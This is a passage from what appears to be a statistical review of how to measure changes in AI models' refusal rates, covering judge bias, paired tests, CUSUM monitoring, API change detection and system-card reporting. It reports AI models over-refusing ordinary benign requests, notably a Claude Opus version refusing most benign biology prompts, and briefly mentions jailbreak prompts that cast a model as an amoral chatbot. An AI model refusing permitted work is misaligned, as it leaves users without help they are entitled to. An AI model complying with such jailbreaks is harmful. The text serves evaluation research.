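bias = (1 − p)(1 − specificity) − p(1 − sensitivity)

The measured change in refusal rate equals the true change plus the judge's bias on the new version minus its bias on the old version. The judge's errors cancel completely only if the two biases are equal.

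An update that makes refusals softer can break this condition. Suppose the written rule counts partial refusals as refusals, and the judge catches 97% of blunt refusals but only 50% of partial ones. Out of 100 prompts, the old version bluntly refuses 36 and partially refuses 4, while the new version bluntly refuses 20 and partially refuses 20, so both refuse 40. The judge catches about 37 of the old version's refusals and 29 of the new version's, and mislabels about two of each version's other responses as refusals. The measured rate therefore falls from 38.7% to 31.2%, although the true rate is unchanged. More prompts would make this false drop more statistically significant.

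The difference in accuracy assumed here is realistic. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports 97% agreement on full refusals but only 49% on partial ones. Its automatic classifier was still about 92% accurate overall, partly because 86% of the responses were full refusals. Another judge could err in the opposite direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that WildGuard, a widely used classifier, labelled some partially helpful responses as refusals when human annotators were divided. If training replaces some blunt refusals with partial answers, as OpenAI's did for GPT-5, one judge could therefore measure a large fall in refusals and another no change.

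Style alone can change a judge's verdict. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) rewrote responses as stories, which barely changed how humans labelled them but raised the share of unsafe responses that three safety judges missed by 12 to 24 percentage points. *Style Over Substance* (2026) found that adding one decorative sentence changed 8% to 20% of some judges' verdicts. It recommends restyling the responses, scoring them again and reporting how many verdicts change. Both studies tested verdicts about harm, so the effect on refusal labels may differ in size.

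Crayton measured the effect on a real comparison. Six models answered questions about invented films, cities and scientists, and an automatic scorer flagged unsupported claims. In a balanced sample of 288 responses, the scorer had a good F1 score of 0.92, which combines the share of flagged responses that were flagged correctly with the share of real cases caught. But its false positive rate ranged from 3% to 33% depending on how the question was worded, though with so few responses, that range could partly be chance. A comparison of 300 matched cases gives more direct evidence. By the scorer's labels, a follow-up expressing certainty raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points compared with a neutral one. By the labels of a second language model, used as the reference, the rise was only 2.3 points. The 95% interval for the difference between these estimates was 1.3 to 12.8 points.

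Correcting both versions' results with judge error rates measured on only one version can increase the error. In the example of softer refusals, using the judge's error rates on the old version would turn the false drop of 7.5 points into one of 8.4. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case on biology questions. One model was 4.8 points more accurate than the other, but the raw judgements put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind. Using separate error rates for each model in the same formula gave an interval more than 100 points wide. The judge was close to guessing on one model's answers, which is unlikely with refusals, but the same problem can arise whenever the judge's accuracy differs between versions.

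### Why studies disagree about judge noise

Kaplan attributed only 2% to 16% of the variability to the classifier, while Messing found that judges were the largest source of error. These findings are compatible because they concern different errors.

Messing took 141 responses from four models to prompts in AILuminate, a public safety benchmark. Three judge models rated each response safe or unsafe, repeatedly and under several wordings of the instructions. Messing then used a statistical model to estimate how much each part of the process contributed to the variance of the average rating. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8%, disagreements between judges about particular responses for 16.7%, and differences in how judges reacted to the wording for 12.4%. Variation between repeated readings by the same judge accounted for less than 0.5%.

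In this application and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would roughly halve the standard error of the safety rating. Confidence intervals based on the corrected errors describe a rate meant to hold across judges, and Messing notes that they are too wide if the evaluator cares only about the judges actually used.

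Kaplan's figure comes from a check in which one classifier labeled 600 replies twice and gave the same label 98.5% of the time. This measures the classifier's consistency, but it could have made the same mistakes both times. The comparisons used the same classifier for both versions, so any overall tendency to be strict or lenient mostly canceled out. The figure doesn't show whether another judge would have found the same change.

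| Error | Do more responses reduce it? | Does using one judge for both versions remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Different labels on repeated readings | Yes | No |
| The same error rates for both versions | No | The false change disappears, but real changes still shrink |
| Different error rates for the two versions | No | No |

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured an error like the one in the last row. Nine judges scored answers from 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each) on a scale from 0 to 5. For a comparison between systems on n questions with g judges, the error variance has the form

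A/n + C/g + E/(n × g)

A is the variation in how systems compare from question to question, C is the variation in how judges treat particular systems, and E is the remaining noise. A judge adds to C by favouring a particular system's style, but not by being equally harsh on every system. C is not divided by n, so adding questions cannot reduce it. With one judge and unlimited questions, the smallest detectable difference was still 0.40 to 1.09 points, depending on the benchmark.

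Those limits come from a panel that included a deliberately weak judge, and the problem was smaller with six current judges. It nearly disappeared when judges chose the better of two answers shown side by side, although an answer then won 8.6 percentage points more often when shown first than when shown second. Anand also compared quality scores across different models. Two versions of one model usually write more alike, so C should be smaller for them, unless the update changed how the model refuses.

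Kaplan's own results give a reason to be cautious about relying on consistency. The classifier had to label even replies that misunderstood the question. When Kaplan excluded those replies, the main findings held, but a marginal six-point effect of risky financial advice on Qwen's self-interest score was no longer significant.

### Keeping the judge fixed and checking it

The judge's instructions affect its verdicts as much as the choice of model does. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 twelve versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm, and had it judge the same stored responses with each. The measured rate of harmful responses from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Rewording the instructions without changing their structure changed the rate by up to 20.1 percentage points. Copyright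 requests were the most sensitive, with the rate changing by 39.6 percentage points, while verdicts on harassment never changed.

The wording of the judge's instructions affected the comparison even when both models were judged with the same instructions. In Zhang's data, DeepSeek V3 had a higher harmful-response rate than GPT-4.1 under every wording, but the gap ranged from about 10 to 32 points. A fixed judge can therefore badly misestimate the size of a change even when it gets the direction right.

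An evaluator should keep the exact judge model, its instructions and its settings fixed, and store every response with its label. If the judge has to change, the new one should relabel the old responses. Relabelling a fixed set of stored responses at each test also shows whether a company has altered a hosted judge without changing its name. Because the responses are identical, any shift in their average label beyond the judge's usual inconsistency must come from a change to the judge.

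Using several judges makes the result less dependent on any one of them. *CyclicJudge* assigns judges to items in rotation, which costs no more than using a single judge and cancels their average differences in strictness. On one benchmark of response quality, a single randomly chosen judge disagreed with the full panel about the winner 51% of the time, and rotation cut this to 20%. In a before-and-after test, the same judge should label both versions' responses to a given prompt. Rotation cannot remove a bias that all the judges share, such as a tendency to miss partial refusals.

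Only human labels of responses from both versions can show whether such a bias has changed. The raters should not know which version wrote a response or how the judge labelled it. They also need the written rule for partial answers, because people disagree too. The three annotators in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* agreed with one another on 90% to 95% of responses.

The simplest check is to have people label both versions' responses to a random sample of prompts, then subtract the judge's average error in the change from the measured change. If the judge mislabels about 3% of each version's responses and its errors are independent, the standard error of this adjustment is about √(0.06/m) for m prompts. This is 1.7 percentage points for 200 prompts and 1 point for 600, so a small sample can reveal a large false change but cannot confirm a two-point change. Crayton had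 48 labelled responses per condition, and one corrected difference had an interval from −15 to +20 points.

Raters use their time better by reading every pair in which the judge's verdict changed. In the 200-prompt example with one response per prompt, they would read about 18 pairs and catch most cases where a blunt refusal became a partial refusal that the judge missed. This also removes false changes, as it did in Kadadekar's batching experiment. The raters also need to read a random sample of the unchanged pairs, weighted by the number of such pairs, because the verdict stays the same when the judge misses a new refusal.

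## Observations of deployed models over time

Outside researchers can send prompts to a public chatbot, but they usually don't know when or how the developer changed it. Kaplan reviewed several studies that measured deployed models more than once and found that none reported the smallest change it could have detected. When a study counted refusals, readers can often use the published totals to estimate how much of the measured change could be noise.

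### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They sent each version 100 sensitive questions that a model should not answer directly, at a temperature of 0.1, and labelled the responses by hand. The share of questions GPT-4 answered fell from 21% in March to 5% in June, while GPT-3.5's share rose from 2% to 8%.

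The totals limit the p-values McNemar's test could give. The evidence that GPT-4 changed is weakest if it had refused all five of the questions it answered in June when asked them in March. That would mean 21 changes towards refusal and 5 towards answering, which still gives a p-value of only 0.25%, so GPT-4 almost certainly did refuse more. For GPT-3.5 the p-value is between 3% and 11%, depending on how many of the two questions it answered in March were among the eight it answered in June, so the evidence of a change is borderline at best.

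They also put each question inside a jailbreak, a story in which the model is told to play an amoral chatbot. GPT-4 answered 78% of these in March and 31% in June. GPT-3.5 fell from 100% to 96%, a difference of four answers, and four changes in the same direction have a p-value of 12.5%.

The largest change was on a survey of 1,506 opinion questions. GPT-4 gave an opinion on 97.6% of them in March and on 22.1% in June, when it often replied that it had no personal opinions. Chen and colleagues also ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on the survey, which amounts to a null run. The two runs differed on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, while 27% of the opinions changed between versions. The GPT-3.5 figures measure which opinion the model chose, not whether it refused. If refusals on the 100 sensitive questions varied as much between runs, the minimum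 detectable change would be between 4.7 and 7.4 points, a range that includes GPT-3.5's six-point change.

OpenAI offered the March and June versions as separate dated models. The study therefore shows that an update can change refusals a great deal, but not that a model changed while its name stayed the same.

### Three versions of Claude Opus

In May 2026, *RefusalBench* tested 19 models on 141 biology prompts in 47 sets of three. Each set applies the same protein-design task to a harmless human protein (benign), a protein from a dangerous pathogen (borderline), and a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly regulated pathogens (dual-use). Every model responded five times to each prompt at a temperature of 0.7, and three judge models voted on each response's label.

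Three of the 19 models were successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. All three went through the same test at the same time, so a change in the judges or prompts cannot explain the differences between them.

| Refusal rate | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Borderline | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Dual-use | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All prompts | 75.0% | 75.0% | 90.9% |

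The study matched individual responses and applied McNemar's test. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 differed on 6 of 703 pairs, three in each direction. Between 4.6 and 4.7, 112 pairs changed towards refusal and one changed back. Counting pairs overstates the evidence, because most of the 112 came from the same 23 prompts. But the majority verdict moved towards refusal on all 23 prompts and moved the other way on none. If the model had not changed, a result this one-sided would occur about once in four million tests.

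The paper's Wilson intervals also treat repeated responses to the same prompt as independent. For Opus 4.7 on benign prompts, using the 47 prompts as the sample size instead of the 235 responses widens the interval from 70.8%–81.6% to about 63%–86%, still far above the earlier version's 33%.

The comparison of Opus 4.5 with 4.6 also gives an estimate of how much a frontier model's refusals vary within a prompt, which the experiments on repeated prompts lack. The share of verdicts that differ between two versions is at least the sum of their within-prompt variances. That share is 0.85% here, so the within-prompt variance averages at most 0.43%, or about 2% of the total variance of a single response. Four of the five responses to each prompt therefore added almost no information. One response per prompt would have shown about 22 changes towards refusal between 4.6 and 4.7 and probably none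 in the other direction. Other kinds of prompt may give much less stable results.

Opus 4.7 refused more prompts than its predecessors, but 21 of the 23 newly refused prompts were benign, and Opus already refused every dual-use prompt. Because the overall refusal rate alone can make a model look safer in such cases, *RefusalBench* reports Youden's J, the dual-use refusal rate minus the benign one, which fell from 0.67 to 0.23 for Opus. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had the highest overall refusal rate of the 19 models, at 94.6%, but a J of only 0.04, because it refused benign prompts almost as often as dual-use ones. xAI's Grok 4.20 refused 46.3% of prompts and had the highest J, 0.79.

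J depends on which prompts a model should refuse, but the dual-use prompts describe research that could be legitimate. Replacing them with 15 plainly harmful prompts raises Gemini 3.1 Pro's J from 0.13 to 0.92. The paper also defines a strict refusal in three different ways. The choice of definition doesn't change Opus's refusal rate on dual-use prompts, but GPT-5.4 Mini's rate is 42.1% if deflections count as refusals and empty or irrelevant responses do not, and 31.0% if empty or irrelevant responses count and deflections do not.

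### Changes behind one name

A provider can also change a model without changing its name. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes changing how the same model is delivered from replacing the model itself. In both cases an auditor sees the same name and can't tell from the old results that they are out of date.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found what looks like a change of this kind. In October 2025 they tested "gpt-5-chat-latest", a name that OpenAI's programming interface (API) offers for the current chat model. Another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 14 conversations of 20 turns each. They compared the results with those from SpiralBench, an earlier project that used the same 14 opening prompts in August. In August the model showed about ten times as much negative behaviour, such as flattery, as positive behaviour,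 such as pushing back. In October the ratio was roughly reversed.

Fourteen conversations is a small sample, and the two rounds came from different projects, so a difference in set-up could have contributed. However, GPT-4o scored about the same in both rounds, so a general change in the simulated user or the grader is an unlikely explanation. Kirgis and colleagues did not measure refusals, so their result doesn't show whether refusals changed too.

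Refusals have decreased in some newer models and increased in others. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a study of eight models that accept both images and text, found that newer GPT and Claude models gave substantially fewer standard refusals than their predecessors, the opposite of the change in Opus 4.7 on biology prompts. The newer Qwen model in the study refused slightly more than its predecessor.

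*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) sets up a public tracker for such changes in biology. It uses 398 prompts that models should refuse for general users and 144 that they should answer. If an update changed 5% of the verdicts, with one response per prompt, the minimum detectable change would be 3.1 percentage points on the first list and 5.2 on the second. A tracker of this design would therefore detect smaller changes in refusals of risky prompts than in over-refusal.

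### Detecting that something changed

Running a full refusal test every hour would be expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper check. Some services report log probabilities for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. The monitor sends the single letter "x", asks for one token of output and records these values. It repeats this in two periods, averages the values for each token within each period, and measures the gap between the two periods' averages. It then shuffles the responses between the periods many times to estimate how large a gap noise alone would produce.

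The method was tested on 290 altered versions of five small models, made by further training, deleting weights or adding noise. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.915, meaning that comparing a model with an altered version gave a larger gap than comparing the model with itself about 91.5% of the time. A test with 100 algebra questions had an AUC of 0.878. The intervals for the two figures overlap, so the method's clearer advantage is its cost. At GPT-4.1's prices, monitoring one model hourly costs $0.14 a year with this method, against $332 with the algebra test.

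Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model from a particular provider, every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with publicly downloadable weights. Nobody has confirmed these changes. Two of the providers they contacted did not reply, and two others declined to give details. The accuracy figure from the laboratory test doesn't apply to these 37 changes because they were found with a much stricter rule, which required the gap between one day and the next to exceed its recent average by 12 standard deviations.

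A change in log probabilities doesn't show that refusals changed. One of the 37 was probably a superficial change in how the system splits text into tokens. The monitor can also miss changes that matter. For example, a separate filter that blocks only harmful requests wouldn't affect the response to "x". An alarm is therefore a good reason to run a full refusal test, but the evaluator should also run one at regular intervals.

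Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, reported log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes without them, using prompts for which two or more first tokens are tied as most likely. Even a small change to the model can break the tie and alter the output. The paper reports costs 30 times lower than existing methods.

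### Weekly tests and the CUSUM chart

Suppose an evaluator tests a deployed model every week for a year, each time at the 5% level. If nothing changes and the tests are independent, the evaluator should expect 2.6 false alarms, and the chance of at least one is 93%. Requiring a p-value below 0.1% each week would lower that chance to about 5%, but would also make real changes harder to detect.

An e-process keeps the risk of ever raising a false alarm below 5%, but it can be very slow to detect a late change. Suppose an evaluator sends 100 new harmless prompts a week and uses as the e-process the cumulative likelihood ratio for an over-refusal rate of 10% against 5%. While the rate stays at 5%, the logarithm of this ratio falls by about 1.67 a week. If the rate rises to 10% after a year, the logarithm starts to grow by about 2.07 a week and takes 42 weeks just to return to zero, where it started.

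The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, prevents this by never letting the total fall below zero. Its update rule is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ)

where ℓₜ is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for week t. As in Wald's test, each refusal adds 0.693 and each answer subtracts 0.054. The chart raises an alarm when S passes a threshold h. In this example h is 5.3, and the over-refusal rate rises from 5% to 10% after week 4:

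| Week | Refusals in 100 | ℓ | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −1.67 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | +0.57 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 4 | −2.42 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | −0.92 | 0 |
| 5 | 9 | +1.32 | 1.32 |
| 6 | 11 | +2.81 | 4.13 |
| 7 | 10 | +2.07 | 6.20 (alarm) |

The betting picture also gives a lower bound on the average time to a false alarm. Suppose a new bettor joins every week with a wealth of 1, and all of them bet on 10%. S reaches h only when the most successful bettor has a wealth of eʰ. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, so the bettors' combined wealth at the alarm equals, on average, the number of weeks, since each bettor brought in 1. The average time to a false alarm is therefore at least eʰ weeks, or 200 weeks for h = 5.3.

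A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay in detecting a change. With h = 5.3, the chart takes about three weeks on average to detect a rise to 10%. Raising h to 7.6 extends the guaranteed average time to a false alarm from 200 weeks to 2,000 and adds about one week to the delay. With that higher threshold, the alarm in the run above would not yet have sounded in week 7. Unlike an e-process, the chart will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough, so anyone who sees an alarm should run a fixed-size test on new responses before reporting a change.

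As with Wald's test, the guarantee depends on an accurate baseline. If the over-refusal rate had always been 8%, the chart would raise a false alarm after about eight weeks on average. The total rises on average only when the refusal rate exceeds about 7.2%, so the chart would be slow to detect a lasting increase from 5% to 7%. To detect an increase that small, an evaluator can choose 7% as the alternative, but will need more data.

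### Monitoring with few human labels

A CUSUM chart that relies on an automated judge can also raise an alarm because the judge has changed. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines many automatic labels with a few human ones. The simplest version of the method uses the human labels to estimate the judge's average error and subtracts it from the automatic estimate, as an evaluator can when comparing two versions. The result is unbiased however poor the automatic labels are, although better labels make it more precise. The method then computes a confidence sequence for the average error rate since monitoring began, and raises an alarm when the sequence's lower limit exceeds the baseline by more than a tolerated amount.

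Their main test with language models used question answering, not refusals. Each time step had one response with a true label and 15 without. They introduced harder questions at step 200, and the average error rate passed the tolerated limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm about 220 steps later, at about step 500, while a method that used only the true labels took about 250 steps. In another comparison, replacing a small labelling model with GPT-4.1 brought the average alarm forward from step 509 to step 450.

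These delays are for a total false alarm allowance of 25%, and an allowance of 5% would make them longer. Averaging over the whole period also delays the alarm. If over-refusal rose to 10% after 50 weeks at 5%, the average since the start would take another 34 weeks to exceed 7%, even with perfect measurements. The method therefore suits an evaluator enforcing a limit on the long-run average. To catch a sudden change, the evaluator could use the corrected estimates in a chart that gives older data less weight.

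### Other reasons a refusal rate can change

Even a correct alarm doesn't show what changed. Xie notes that the change may be in the model, the users' prompts, the tools and documents connected to the model, or the company's refusal policy.

Changes to system prompts are one possible cause of changes in refusal rates. Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of Grok with an altered system prompt. *RefusalBench* measured the possible effect by giving five models 36 of its prompts under four alternative conditions, one with no system prompt. The refusal rates of the two Anthropic models varied by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of the other three varied by 26.7 to 86.7 points, mostly because one system prompt told the model to refuse when in doubt. The Anthropic range was small partly because its models refused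 some prompts every time. On benign prompts alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate ranged from 41.7% to 61.7%.

Refusals can also come from a separate content filter. On the 15 plainly harmful prompts in *RefusalBench*, every refusal by an Anthropic model was a filter notice rather than text written by the model. The jump in refusals from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 could therefore reflect a stricter filter, a change in the model or both. Evaluators should record filter notices separately from written refusals, because this helps identify the cause of a change and whether the rate may differ through another provider.

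The website and the API can also give different results. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the pseudo-scientific statement in all 15 website runs but rated it through the API. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often on the ChatGPT website as through the API. They also note that ChatGPT sends some sensitive conversations to a different model that reasons before answering, which an API test of a single model would miss. A comparison over time should use the same interface on both dates, preferably the one that real users use.

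Refusal rates measured in real conversations depend on what people ask. Suppose a model refuses 60% of risky requests and 1% of ordinary ones. If risky requests make up 1% of traffic, its overall refusal rate is 1.6%. If their share doubles, the rate rises to 2.2% with no change in the model.

Refusals can change the traffic. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared what users of 15 deployed models did after near-identical requests that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. For about half of the models that Kireyev could measure precisely, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. In one deployment, persistent users tried the refused request again. Such retries can make one request appear in the logs as several refusals. A fixed list of prompts avoids both problems, though it provides little information about requests that users have only recently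 begun to make.

The prompts in a fixed list may enter a later model's training data. Chen and colleagues published all their prompts and responses, and Marshall and colleagues offer theirs to developers for testing before release. A model trained on such prompts might refuse them reliably while treating similar requests as before. To check for this, an evaluator can keep half of the list private and compare the change in refusal rate on the two halves. With 100 prompts in each half, the difference between the two changes has twice the standard error of the average change over all 200, so this check is much less precise than the main test.

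## How refusal rates and changes are reported

Developers usually publish refusal rates in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Recent cards from Anthropic and OpenAI give separate results for harmful and harmless prompts, put earlier models in the same tables, and often include some measure of uncertainty. But they leave out numbers that a reader needs to tell whether a difference between two models is more than chance.

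### Anthropic's harmless-response rates

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers harmful and benign prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages. For harmful prompts, it gives the share of responses that did not help with the harm, which isn't quite a refusal rate. In one of the card's examples of a weaker response, Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose but then described in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic deliberately grades this test strictly, and many of the responses that failed had discouraged drug use.

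These are the results for three models without a system prompt:

| Model | Harmless responses to harmful prompts | Refusals of benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% (± 0.73%) | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% (± 0.16%) | 0.09% (± 0.02%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% (± 0.21%) | 0.01% (± 0.01%) |

In the tables, Anthropic does not give the number of prompts or repeats, or say whether ± means a standard error or a 95% interval. It refers readers to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 for the methods. If the ranges are 95% intervals for independent responses, ±0.16 at Opus 5's rate implies about 53,000 responses, while ±0.73 at Fable 5.1's rate implies about 3,600. Either Anthropic collected far fewer responses from Fable 5.1, the newer model, or it computed the two intervals differently.

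Fable 5.1's rate is 1.67 points below Opus 5's. If the two rates come from separate samples, the 95% interval for the fall is 0.9 to 2.4 points if the ± figures are 95% intervals, and 0.2 to 3.1 points if they are standard errors. Both exclude zero, so the fall is probably real. The main doubt is whether the seven languages' lists are translations of the same prompts that the calculation treated as independent. If so, the standard errors could be up to 2.6 times too small, and correcting them by that much would make even the narrower interval include zero. Comparing the models prompt by prompt would probably narrow the interval again, but that requires data for each prompt.

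The reasoning setting may also differ between the two models. Anthropic pools responses with reasoning on and off for models that offer both, but Fable 5.1 always reasons. According to the card, figures for earlier models differ from those in previous cards because of "routine evaluation updates". This suggests that Anthropic retested or regraded the earlier models, as a fair comparison requires. Because of these updates, the figures for both models should come from the same card.

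The 0% for benign prompts has no interval. If it came from 3,600 independent responses, the upper bound would be 0.08%, close to Opus 5's 0.09%. With 50,000 responses, it would be 0.006%. Some of the other intervals include impossible values. In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.1's over-refusal rate as 0.08% ± 0.09%, which extends below zero, and the Fable 5.1 card gives 99.90% ± 0.15% for harmless responses on child safety, which extends above 100%. A Wilson interval would stay between 0% and 100%.

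The summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the harmless-response rate as "slightly lower" than Opus 5's but gives no figure. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the next model's card, Zvi Mowshowitz saw "noticeable slippage" on some of the safeguards metrics, but suspected that the model was often right and the grading rubric wrong. Human labels for a sample of responses from both models could settle whether the rubric was wrong, which more precise rates could not do.

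### Blocks and fallback answers

Fable also has separate classifiers that block some requests about cybersecurity and biology. When they block a request, an older Claude model answers instead. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure of about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, measured in early testing across three products. That figure could describe a fall from 10% of requests to 4.5%, or from 0.1% to 0.045%, so readers need both rates and the number of requests behind them to interpret it. The change also depends on whether people made the same kinds of request to both models.

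When Fable 5 came out, testers disagreed about whether a blocked request that another model answers should count as a refusal. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis included these fallback answers in its scores, while Vals AI, another tester, published one score that included them and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Publishing both scores is better, because some users want to know whether they will get an answer and others want to know which model will write it.

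### What one published difference can show

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 95% intervals for some tests and not for others. On a fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0% (53.9% to 64.1%) and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% (88.4% to 94.4%). A separate OpenAI post gives the same two rates without intervals, which does little harm because the gap is far too large to be noise. The choice of prompts matters more. They came from attacker models instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so low scores for those models were to be expected, as the card notes. The gap shows that Astra resists these attacks much better, but it may overstate the difference on attacks that weren't tuned to its predecessors.

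In the card's table of biology refusals, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided over-refusal on 98.9% of benign prompts, and its successor, GPT-6 Sol, did so on 96.4%. The over-refusal rate therefore rose from 1.1% to 3.6%, which OpenAI calls a modest increase. The table gives no sample sizes or confidence intervals, so readers can't tell from it whether the increase is noise.

The rounded scores give a clue to the sample size. The six models in that row scored 0.917, 0.989, 0.989, 0.978, 0.964 and 0.958. If each score is the fraction of responses that passed, and every model gave the same number of responses, the smallest number that fits all six scores is 360. With 360 responses, GPT-5.6 Sol would have refused 4 times and GPT-6 Sol 13 times.

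Suppose these were 360 different prompts, each sent once. The evidence for a change is weakest if the two models refused entirely different prompts, so that 13 prompts went from answered to refused and 4 from refused to answered. McNemar's test then gives a p-value of 4.9%. If the new model refused the same four prompts and nine others, the p-value is 0.4%. The rise is significant at the 5% level in either case. Astra's over-refusal rate on these prompts was 2.2%, twice that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but this difference could easily be noise, since 8 refusals against 4 cannot give a p-value below 12.5% on the same test.

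But 360 responses could also come from 36 prompts run ten times each. The nine extra refusals might then all come from one prompt, which would be weak evidence about benign biology requests in general. A reader also can't tell whether the judge was equally accurate on both models. GPT-6 Sol's answers on a health benchmark were about 45% shorter than its predecessor's, and a judge might treat shorter answers differently. OpenAI also notes that its figures for earlier models may come from versions later than those it launched, so the 1.1% may not describe GPT-5.6 Sol at launch.

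Elsewhere the card describes several declines as "not statistically significant" without naming a test. One is a decline in Astra's score on hateful requests that combine text and images. Without an interval, a reader can't tell whether the data rule out a large decline or the sample was too small to detect one. NIST's distinction between a fixed benchmark and the wider population also applies here.

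### Computing the missing numbers with evalci

An evaluator who stores each response as a row in a table can compute most of these numbers in seconds. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free Python library for this. Each row holds the prompt's identifier, the model and a score, which for refusals would be 1 or 0. Two optional columns hold the prompt's category and the repeat number. The library can also read results directly from two common evaluation programs, lm-evaluation-harness and HELM.

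The evalci library has six functions, which compute intervals for a single rate, compare two models, compare many models with a correction for multiple tests, compute intervals for grouped data, estimate sample sizes and write the result as a sentence. For a paired comparison, it offers McNemar's test, a bootstrap test and a permutation test. If the two models behave the same way, each prompt's change is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the permutation test flips the signs at random many times and counts how often the average change is at least as large as the observed one. Chandrahas checked the library's results against an established statistics package and, for small samples, against a complete list of the possible sign flips.

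Evaluators who use it for refusals still have to average each prompt's repeats before comparing two versions. The interval for the change is calculated by resampling prompts, so it has zero width if no verdict changed, as a Wald interval does at 100%. The standard sample-size formula treats the two models as independent, so it usually overestimates how many prompts a paired test needs, although a simulation option can account for difficulty shared between the models. None of the six functions tests for equivalence, allows for early stopping or corrects for the judge's errors.

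### Testing many harm categories

Sixteen policy areas in seven languages make 112 combinations. If an update changed nothing and an evaluator tested each combination at the 5% level, an average of five to six would show a significant change. With only 20 categories, the chance of at least one false positive is still 64% if the tests are independent.

The Holm correction, which the study of Indian languages used for its 24 tests, limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is more lenient. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false alarms among the changes that the evaluator reports. Suppose tests of 20 categories give these seven smallest p-values, with the other 13 all above 5%:

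| Rank | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 2 | 0.21% | 0.26% | 0.50% |
| 3 | 0.60% | 0.28% | 0.75% |
| 4 | 1.10% | 0.29% | 1.00% |
| 5 | 1.20% | 0.31% | 1.25% |
| 6 | 3.10% | 0.33% | 1.50% |
| 7 | 4.40% | 0.36% | 1.75% |

Without a correction, the evaluator would report seven changes. Holm's method leaves two, because it stops at the first p-value above its limit, which is the third. The Benjamini–Hochberg method sets the limit for each p-value at 5% times its rank, divided by 20. The largest p-value within its limit is the fifth, so the evaluator reports that change and all those with smaller p-values. This gives five changes, including the fourth, whose p-value is above its limit.

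The choice between the Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg corrections can decide whether a difference counts as significant. Chandrahas compared all 36 pairs of nine language models on a general-knowledge test of about 14,000 questions. After the Holm correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not significant. By an ordinary two-sample calculation, the uncorrected p-values for those three gaps were between about 2% and 3%, and those for the other 33 pairs were lower. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, all 36 differences would therefore have been significant.

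Holm is the better choice when a single false claim would be harmful, such as a public statement that an update weakened refusals on child safety. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first screening, after which the evaluator confirms the changes on new prompts. Either way, the correction has to cover every test the evaluator ran, including those left out of the report.

Correcting for multiple comparisons also makes small categories nearly useless for detecting changes. If 200 prompts are split equally among 20 categories, each category has ten. With one response per prompt, McNemar's test can meet Holm's first threshold of 0.25% only if all ten verdicts change in the same direction. A larger category needs about 1.9 times as many prompts to meet that threshold with 80% power as it would for a single test at the 5% level.

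An evaluator who wants to show that refusals stayed within a margin in all 20 categories doesn't need a correction for multiple tests. If refusals changed too much in even one category, the claim is false, and the test of that category has at most a 5% chance of missing the change. But all 20 equivalence tests must succeed, so each category needs a large sample.

### What a report should contain

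| Contents | Reason |
|---|---|
| Separate refusal rates for harmful and benign prompts, with intervals | More refusals are good on one list and bad on the other |
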